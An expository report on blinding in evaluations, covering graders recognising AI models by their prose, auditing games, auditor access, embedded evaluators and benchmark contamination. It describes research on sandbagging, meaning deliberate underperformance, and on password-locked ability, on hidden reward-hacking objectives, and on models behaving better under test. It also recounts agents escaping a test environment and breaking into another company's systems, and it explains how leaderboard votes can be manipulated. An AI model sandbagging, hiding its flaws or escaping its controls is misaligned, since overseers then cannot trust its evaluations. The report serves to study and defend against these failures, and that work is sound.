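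$$B = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{everyone asked}}$$

If 60 people guess correctly, 25 guess wrongly and 15 say they don't know, the index is (60 − 25)/100, or 0.35. It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly.

Researchers disagree about which values indicate unblinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats 0.2 or more as a sign of unblinding, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, accepts values up to 0.30. The example above exceeds both limits, but with only 100 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52. According to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials*, there is no established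 way to ask the question or analyse the replies.

Researchers calculate the index separately for each group, and one group's index can mislead when most people hope they got the real treatment. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* reports a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which some households received a working filter and others a dummy. Of the 99 respondents with a working filter, 97 guessed that it worked, an index of 0.96. But 74 of the 93 with a dummy also thought theirs worked, an index of −0.61. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the blinding had failed completely, but most people in both groups guessed that their filter worked.

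Averaging the two indices corrects for this. Suppose that everyone makes a guess, and that a share $p_T$ of the treated group and $p_C$ of the control group guess "real treatment". Then

$$\frac{B_T + B_C}{2} = \frac{(2p_T - 1) + (1 - 2p_C)}{2} = p_T - p_C$$

The average is therefore the difference between the groups in how often people guess "real treatment". In an acupuncture trial that *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* reanalysed, 75% of the patients who had real acupuncture and 80% of those who had a sham version guessed that theirs was real. The indices for the two groups are 0.50 and −0.60, but their average is −0.05, which suggests the patients could not tell which version they had. For the water filters the average is about 0.17, so a little information about which filter was real probably reached the participants.

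A more basic objection is that people may guess correctly because the treatment works. A patient whose pain disappears will reasonably assume that the pill was real, even if nobody revealed anything and the placebo was a perfect copy. In 2010, partly for this reason, the CONSORT guide to reporting trials dropped its advice to report such tests. Asking people to guess before the treatment can take effect avoids some of the problem.

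Strong AI models cause the same difficulty. Suppose graders compare a new model with an old one, and the new model gives the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A grader who recognises neither model but always guesses that the better answer came from the new one will be right 70 times and wrong 30 times. The index is then 0.40, above both limits, even though the models' names stayed completely hidden.

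An evaluator can separate the two explanations by asking graders to guess which model wrote answers of equal quality, such as solutions to maths problems that both models got right. The index should then fall to about zero for a grader who relies on quality, but stay high for one who recognises the models' prose.

### Fake evidence in a crime laboratory

Crime laboratories regularly test their analysts, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. In a 1977 national study in the United States, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary casework than on samples they knew were tests.

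Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has slipped fake cases into its analysts' normal work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the process in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the supplier's label and packs the tubes in an ordinary police kit. It invents a suspect and an address and obtains a case number from the police records system. Several police officers have let the division submit requests in their names.

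Fingerprints need more care because state and federal databases hold the staff's prints under their real names. Volunteers therefore register their prints under false names only in the local database. The division uses these prints in test cases involving burglary and other property crimes, for which analysts search only that database.

From 2015 to 2018, the division submitted 973 samples, and analysts identified 51 of them, about 5%, as fakes. That rate is low, given that everyone in the workplace knows fake cases exist. The count would not include fakes that analysts suspected but didn't report.

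The disguised cases have also shown how analysts handle difficult evidence. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 fake firearms cases. None produced an unsatisfactory result, but examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive when the true answer was that the bullets or casings came from the same gun or from different guns. Some of the evidence was poor, so many of those answers may have been reasonable.

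An AI evaluator could test its graders in the same way by adding answers that a panel has already scored. This would be easier than in Houston, because an added answer is just another piece of text in the queue. Repeating an answer several days later, with small changes to its layout, would also show whether a grader is consistent.

### Hidden offsets and fake signals in physics

Physicists sometimes hide results from the people calculating them. Muon g-2, an experiment at the American laboratory Fermilab, measures how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Theorists had already predicted the answer, so the team could have been tempted to look for mistakes only when its result seemed wrong.

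To prevent this, two Fermilab scientists outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its normal speed and kept the setting secret. The offset could be as large as 25 parts per million, more than 50 times the uncertainty of 0.46 parts per million in the first result, published in 2021. The team finished its analysis before learning the true clock speed and the result.

LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, used fake signals instead. In September 2010 a few authorised people secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave from two colliding stars or black holes. The rest of the collaboration spent months analysing the signal and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. The exercise tested the detectors, the software and the scientists' judgement together, but it took a great deal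 of the scientists' time.

AI evaluators could use secret offsets while they decide which faulty questions to drop or how to weight the parts of a test. A colleague would add a different secret number to each model's scores, so that nobody could see which decision helped which company. This would not work for graders, who have to read the models' answers.

### Can graders recognise a model from its prose?

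A computer program can reliably identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a program, called a classifier, to tell the models apart using 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

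Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the text to find out which features identified the models. A classifier still matched 88.9% of the answers to the right model after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words. It matched 73.1% when they replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only the headings, lists and other formatting, and about 50% when it had only the first word, or part of a word. ChatGPT often began with "certainly", for example, while Claude often referred back to the text in the prompt.

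These results suggest that stripping out formatting, as the psychiatric study did, removes real clues but leaves plenty in the choice of words.

Human graders would probably do worse than these classifiers, because nobody studies 10,000 labelled answers from each model. But a person who uses one chatbot every day may learn its habits without trying. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% when the choice was between four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

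An unreleased model is harder to recognise, since graders have never seen its writing, but they may mistake it for another model. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training data, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A grader who made the same mistake and disliked ChatGPT would mark Grok down.

Models are even easier to recognize when someone can choose the question. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes from conversations that mentioned a model's name, so the researchers tried a less obvious way to identify models.

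Researchers collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompt. For each target model, they trained a simple classifier that used word counts to tell whether an answer came from that model or another one. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Maths problems and prompts in languages other than English worked especially well.

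The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only after spotting the target model. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but about 206,000 prompts because the target model rarely appeared. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempts, and it worked with the researchers on defences such as logins and limits on how fast users can submit prompts. These defences make mass voting harder, but they do not stop an individual grader from recognising a model's answer. A professional evaluator can stop graders from writing the prompts, which removes their easiest way to identify a model.

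### How names and familiar prose change scores

Recognising a model matters only if it changes the score. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts that the three models had written. The posts carried the true author's name, a false one or none.

The name "Claude" raised scores regardless of who had written the post, and "Gemini" lowered them. False names alone shifted the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. Votes may have moved more because a small change of opinion can reverse a choice between two similar posts. Human graders may favour different names, so an evaluator would have to test them separately.

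Hiding which model wrote a text does not stop a model from favouring its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text. The better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own text.

A strong model's preference for its own answers is not always a bias, because those answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested models on maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer them. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the problem.

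Leaving a company's model off the panel that judges its products helps, but some favouritism can remain. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, and the new model picks up the older one's writing habits. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from the judge or a closely related model. An evaluator therefore needs to know where a model's training text came from, which developers may not want to reveal.

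### What each disguise destroys

Sun and colleagues also tested several ways of disguising a model's prose. The table gives their results for four smaller models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), where random guessing would identify the right model 25% of the time. The last column adds what a grader could no longer judge properly after each disguise.

| Disguise | Correct identifications | What the grader loses |
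|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | Nothing |
| Tell the model to write one paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% | How much detail it normally gives |
| Tell the model to use plain text | 91.4% | Its normal layout |
| Have another model paraphrase the answer | 92.2% | Its wording and tone |
| Have another model translate the answer into Chinese | 92.7% | Its wording, and any meaning lost in translation |
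| Have another model summarise the answer | 57.5% | Most of the detail |

Only summarizing the answers made the source model much harder to identify, and even then the classifier did more than twice as well as guessing. For the last three rows, however, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on rewritten answers. A grader who knows only a model's original style might do much worse, so the figures probably overstate how well a person could identify the model behind a paraphrase.

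Paraphrasing can also distort the results of a safety test. The paraphrasing model might correct a wrong dose, soften an insult or refuse to repeat dangerous instructions, and the grader would then be scoring the combined work of two models. An evaluator could have someone compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals, but that person could not then grade the same answers blind.

Light editing may reduce a model's preference for its own text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), Mahbub and Feng replaced a few words in the answers with synonyms, and the models judging them favoured their own answers less. When they went further and made the style of the competing answers more uniform, the preference came back. A judge may also recognise its own choice of content or line of argument, and changing those would change what it is supposed to assess.

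An evaluator can mix in decoys, which are answers from other systems, instead of disguising the answers being tested. A grader who recognises some of the prose then still does not know which company ordered the test. However, using nine decoy systems means grading ten times as many answers. Decoys also do little to stop a grader from favouring one company regardless of who paid for the test.

Decoys work best when they resemble the target, which might mean training them to imitate it. Sun and colleagues trained versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart then fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The same training would not work as a disguise for the model under test, because it would change what the evaluator is trying to assess.

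Asking graders to guess which model wrote each answer takes little effort and doesn't require changing the answers. It is better to ask after grading ends, because graders who expect the question may look for clues. If each guess is between two models and nobody says "don't know", 400 guesses are enough to estimate Bang's index to within about 0.10. A high index shows that graders recognised the models, but not whether this affected their scores.

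A separate experiment can measure how author names affect scores. The evaluator takes a set of answers and randomly shows each one with its real author's name, a rival's name or no name. Because chance decides the labels, a consistent difference in scores must come from the names. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points out of 100, 400 answers under each label would be enough to measure the average shift to within about 3 points.

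The false names mislead the graders, so the evaluator should explain the experiment to them afterwards and leave those scores out of the official result. If the names change the scores little, recognising a model's style probably does little harm. If they change the scores a lot, the evaluator should find other graders or report the size of the bias alongside the scores, since none of the disguises in the table can be trusted to remove it.

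## What auditors and red teams find when facts are withheld from them

Graders score one answer at a time, but auditors have to decide where to look. Their success is hard to measure on ordinary models because nobody has a complete list of any model's flaws. Researchers therefore plant flaws they know about, much as the Houston crime laboratory planted fake cases. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. If some of the models have no planted flaw, researchers can also measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

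### A hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an early game of this kind. They trained a model in a sycophantic form of reward hacking, which means seeking high marks in training instead of doing what people want. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only send the model questions through an API (an interface for other software) did not.

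Neither team knew what the flaw was in advance, so that can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that training leaves evidence of the flaw, which auditors can search for if they have the training data. Auditors with only an API have to provoke the behaviour before they can notice it. The comparison doesn't show whether access to the weights or the data mattered more, because one team had both and the other had neither.

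The game also had no clean models, so auditors could not go wrong by suspecting a flaw.

### Two sandbaggers and three clean models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included clean models in its own auditing game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), three or four people prepared five models, and a similar number of auditors tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two did worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was still there. The other three were clean, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

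The auditors received the weights of all five models, but they did not know which were sandbagging or how the other team had trained them. They had to report any accidental exposure to this information. A referee enforced the rules, and a practice game checked for gaps in the information barriers.

In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In phase two, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. A big jump in a model's score after a little training suggests that it had been deliberately underperforming. The auditors did not learn their phase-one results until the game was over.

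| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and falsely accused all three clean models. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the sandbagger they had missed. In phase two, training exposed Cedar, but the auditors dropped their correct suspicion of Oak, so they again caught only one of the two. Their false accusations fell from three to two. They therefore classified two of the five models correctly in phase two, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

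Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, and both figures of 49% fall just below the 50% limit for clearing a model. The auditors' correct verdict on Oak in phase one was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test where it was performing normally.

Many of the false alarms came from harmless habits that looked like evidence of sandbagging. The auditors also ran out of time before training Yew, or training any model on the hacking tasks. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak, though some false alarms on Baobab would have been hard to avoid.

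Training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that test. Some clean models improved too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do could train every model this way without identifying which ones were sandbagging.

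The sample is too small to tell us much about how often auditors succeed in general. Even if the three clean models were a random sample, three false alarms out of three would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as low as 29%. Finding one sandbagger out of two is compatible with almost any detection rate.

False alarms still need measuring, because real flaws may be rare. Suppose five in 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and auditors catch 90% of those but also flag 20% of the clean ones. They would raise about 24 alarms, 19 of them false. A developer who had seen a few false alarms might stop taking any alarm seriously.

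### A benchmark of planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models and replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and made-up citations. Each behaviour appears in four models, 56 in all. The four differ in how the researchers taught the behaviour and how hard they trained the model not to admit to it.

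The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. Another model checked whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model, for a total of 896 investigations with each set of tools.

The investigator found the flaw 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse, and one meant to push the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often underused a tool, could not tell useful signals from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess.

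Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool found it about 85% of the time in models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it found the flaw only about 31% of the time in models trained on examples of the behaviour. A single detection rate for "AI auditors" would hide that difference, and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is more like the flaws that arise by accident.

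*AuditBench* provides no false-alarm rate, because every model has a flaw and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Blindness matters under this scoring because someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time without questioning the model. That is a higher success rate than the best tool achieved. The list is now public and a future investigator may have been trained on it, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should plant new behaviours.

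### Ignorance of the answer and lack of access

A company makes an audit fair by not telling the auditors which flaw it suspects, or whether there is any flaw. But withholding what they need to find out, such as weights, training data, documents and time, makes the audit weak.

People arguing about "black-box" audits, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, often confuse limited access to the model with not knowing what flaw to look for. The British auditors knew nothing about the answer but could examine the model's weights. If a consultant hears about a suspected flaw at the first meeting and then gets only a chat window, the audit is black-box, but that restriction does nothing to keep the consultant unbiased.

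Blinding matters less for red teams. Other people can check whether an attack worked, whatever the attackers knew, so telling a red team about the defences does little to make the test unfair. Withholding that information is useful for finding out how far an outsider without inside help would get. A company that wants to know the worst that could happen should give its red team the details.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued against relying on black-box audits in 2024. Apollo Research, an evaluation company that contributed to the paper, published a short summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which argues that auditors should establish both what a model does and why. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to be able to look inside models, because models can often recognise a test and may behave better during it.

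### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from more access, data and computing power. They used small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors and tried many combinations of the three on different tasks.

In one task, the stand-in auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals barely helped, because the difference is in the model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to measure it.

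Another task was to detect when a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different question. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the auditor's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and more data and computing power did not help. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 on average, which no number of extra queries could have done.

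The third task was to spot lies by four large language models. The auditor scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts without seeing inside the model, and 0.92 after training on only 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a company could have withheld most of its model's internals without lowering the auditor's score much.

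These scores apply to the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. On new kinds of lie, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, in which models under pressure chose answers they would not normally give, more access made detection slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail led the auditor to learn features specific to the lies in its training.

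The study used simplified tasks, and its auditors were not people. But it gives companies and evaluators a better way to negotiate access than choosing between black-box and full access. They can ask which extra access would improve a particular audit, and whether more queries would work instead.

### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses too much. A model can cause harm inside the company developing it long before the public sees it, and its safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with employee-level access. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to do this work.

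Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much too early in development for a final test to have caught it. In the narrow outside investigation that followed, three researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

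Like Apollo, the policy institute IAPS asks for more. Its *Evaluation Awareness* says that outside evaluators, including an American government centre, lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups for a first round of embedded assessments. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo gets selected models and training records, monitoring systems, examples of behaviour those systems have flagged, and conversations with researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

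Apollo will test four specific claims, such as that training did not reward models for subversion. Its evaluators know which claims to check but not whether they are true. This is a reasonable way to test those claims, but the evaluators could still miss a flaw that none of them covers. METR's agreement leaves more room for unexpected findings, because OpenAI chose the training run but METR decides what to look for in it.

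### Familiarity, dependence and expectation

An embedded evaluator gradually learns what employees know, including what they worry about and what they consider settled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, contrasts the deep knowledge of a company's own staff with the fresh perspective of outsiders. Four months of shared meetings give an evaluator more of that knowledge but probably make their perspective less fresh.

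A more specific risk is that evaluators will expect certain findings. An engineer who shows an evaluator ten flagged transcripts provides useful background, but also unintentionally gives the kind of hint that a blind audit is supposed to prevent.

Evaluators also need the company's permission to continue. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* was more troubled by evaluators' fear of losing API access if they speak out than by staff moving between evaluators and companies. A forum comment is weak evidence that this happens, but an embedded team could clearly lose more than an API account. Rules on ownership and payment, such as those in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), address part of the problem.

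Even full access may produce little that outsiders can use, a point made in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings. In the British game, for example, the auditors' probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless habits, so the auditors did not trust them enough to act.

Readers of an audit report cannot see what the auditors saw. Apollo Research has suggested that a third party could inspect a company's secrets and publish only a conclusion. This would protect the secrets, but the public would have to take the conclusion on trust. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo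 can establish it independently. But Apollo is allowed to tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### A blind pass before an informed one

An evaluator can get both a fresh view and inside knowledge by recording a judgment before learning the inside facts. Forensic scientists call this sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile, because an analyst who saw the profile first might read an ambiguous mark as a match. An AI audit could work similarly.

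1. The company lists every flaw it knows of or suspects, and deposits the list with a third party.
2. The auditors receive the weights, training data and technical documents they need, but no incident reports or flagged transcripts. They do not discuss suspected flaws with staff.
3. The auditors record what they looked for, what they found and how confident they are, and deposit that record too.
4. The third party opens both records. Staff explain what they know, and the auditors investigate again.
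5. The final report gives the findings from both passes and the reason for every change.

If the auditors find an immediate danger during the blind pass, they should report it at once. The dated record would still show that they found it without a hint.

The two sealed lists also allow a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks. If the company listed $C$ flaws, the auditors found $B$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

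$$\hat N = \frac{C \times B}{m}$$

Suppose the company lists 10 flaws and the auditors find 12, six of which are also on the company's list. The estimated total is 20. The two lists have 16 distinct flaws between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large. The calculation is invalid if the auditors have already seen the company's list.

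Hints about an AI model are harder to withhold than a suspect's DNA profile in forensic work, because the profile is a single item and the hints are scattered through documents, code comments and training records. Someone outside the auditing team would have to sort these records, and some would be both essential background and a hint. The sorter could also hide embarrassing material by calling it a hint, so the auditors should eventually see everything that was withheld.

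The British game is the closest thing to a trial of this design. The auditors worked blind in two phases, without feedback in between, and then joined the other team to study the models with full knowledge of the answers. But phase two gave the auditors a new method and no new facts about the suspected flaws, so it did not test disclosure. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a technique's success in the final, informed analysis is not strong evidence that it would have worked blind. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo also has two stages, but Apollo sees flagged behaviour and talks with researchers from the start.

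Nobody seems to have tested the full sequence on AI models by telling some teams the company's suspicions at the start and others only after a blind pass. Such an experiment would need about 80 audits of clean models under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 40%. The British auditors spent 48 person-hours per model, and at that pace the experiment would take one person more than four years. AI investigators could do it much faster, but their training data would have to exclude the planted flaws.

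## How held-out AI tests have leaked

Training a model on the answers can spoil any test, whether the answers are planted flaws or solutions to maths problems. Test questions have reached developers and their models through web pages, funding contracts and server logs. Companies have also learned from repeated attempts at the same test, and some models have looked up answers during a test.

### Questions in the training data

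Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many test questions eventually appear. For example, American high-school students took the AIME, a mathematics contest, in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data included web pages up to May 2025, later scored 99.79% on that year's questions. Anthropic says in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it is concerned that contamination may have inflated the score.

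Measuring how much a leak raised a model's score requires comparing the model with a copy that never saw the questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch to make this kind of comparison. They added as many as 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems, to ordinary training text.

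Models that saw ten or fewer copies of the test problems did about as badly as models that had seen none. With about 100 copies, which made up 2% of the largest model's training text, scores rose to nearly the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

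These models were too small to solve competition problems they had not already seen, so the experiment does not show how much contamination raises a capable model's score. A model that can already solve 90% of a test has only 10 percentage points to gain. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test, but training on additional fresh text weakened the effect. Commercial models are both larger and trained on far more text, so it is hard to predict how many copies would raise their scores.

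A leak can leave traces in a model long before it changes the score. One place to look is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of $t$ tokens, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 36 means the model predicts the text about as well as a guess among 36 equally likely tokens each time.

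Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of models trained without the MATH test. From it they estimated that perplexity on the test's official solutions would level off at about 36, however much computing power went into training. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test had lower perplexity than that. With 316 copies, the estimated limit fell to about 1.04, which is nearly perfect recall. The figure of 36 is extrapolated from five small models, though, and a large model could score below it without any leak.

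An outsider who examines a finished model therefore needs a baseline to compare its results with. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, used reworded problems as the baseline in an early survey of 31 open models. They cut off each problem and its solution at five random points and checked whether the model could supply the next five tokens exactly, then repeated this with three versions that ChatGPT had reworded. In their worked example, a model gets 38.47% of the passages right in the original wording and 21.52% in the reworded versions. This relative drop of 44% suggests that the model has memorized the original wording and not just learned the subject.

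The small model Qwen-1.8B completed every sampled passage in 25 problems from MATH's test set. That is only 0.5% of the test, and a few short passages of mathematics may be easy to guess. About half of the 31 models also appeared to have trained on the practice problems supplied with such tests, which is allowed but makes comparisons unfair when developers don't disclose it. The method can miss training on the test itself, because it compares the drop on practice problems with the drop on test problems. A model that had trained equally on both would look like one that had seen neither.

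*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) detects leakage using the order of multiple-choice options, which doesn't affect what a question means. Four options can appear in 24 different orders, and there should be no particular reason for a model that has never seen the question to assign the published order the highest probability. Of 35 open models checked this way on four tests, the Qwen family showed the most leakage.

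Some test makers put a long random code, called a marker string, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. Outsiders can give a model the first part of the code and see whether it completes the rest. If 16 hexadecimal characters are missing, a random guess would be right about once in 18 billion billion tries, so a correct answer is very strong evidence that the model trained on the code. It doesn't prove that the model trained on the questions, because people also quote these codes when they discuss them. Neither check works if someone copies the questions without the code.

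Another way to check for leaked test data is to change a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it chooses a less likely word. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly halved, but those of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. One unusual word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and longer solutions give this more chances to happen. An evaluator who can control the temperature could treat such a steep drop as a reason to investigate.

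### FrontierMath: the developer owned the questions

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems that would typically take a research mathematician hours or days to solve. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or type them into online editors. The news site Ars Technica reported that the questions remained unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

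On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch posted a new version of its paper the same day, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from naming its funder, or revealing that OpenAI had access to much of the data, until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing, and it would receive the questions for those. Epoch could test any company's model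 and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

When OpenAI announced its score, nobody outside the company could check it on problems that OpenAI didn't have. In its first reply on the forum, Epoch mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen and that allowed independent checks. But Epoch's lead mathematician had written that Epoch was still developing that set and could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test, although he personally believed the score was legitimate.

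OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. People replying to the post wanted the promise in writing, although one of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others noticed that the promise still allowed adaptive overfitting, in which OpenAI would test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. A contract for a held-out test should therefore limit how often the developer may run the test, as well as what it may train on.

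Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It also withheld more of the benchmark from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table compares how OpenAI's models did on the held-out problems and the rest, with figures from that post and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

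| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

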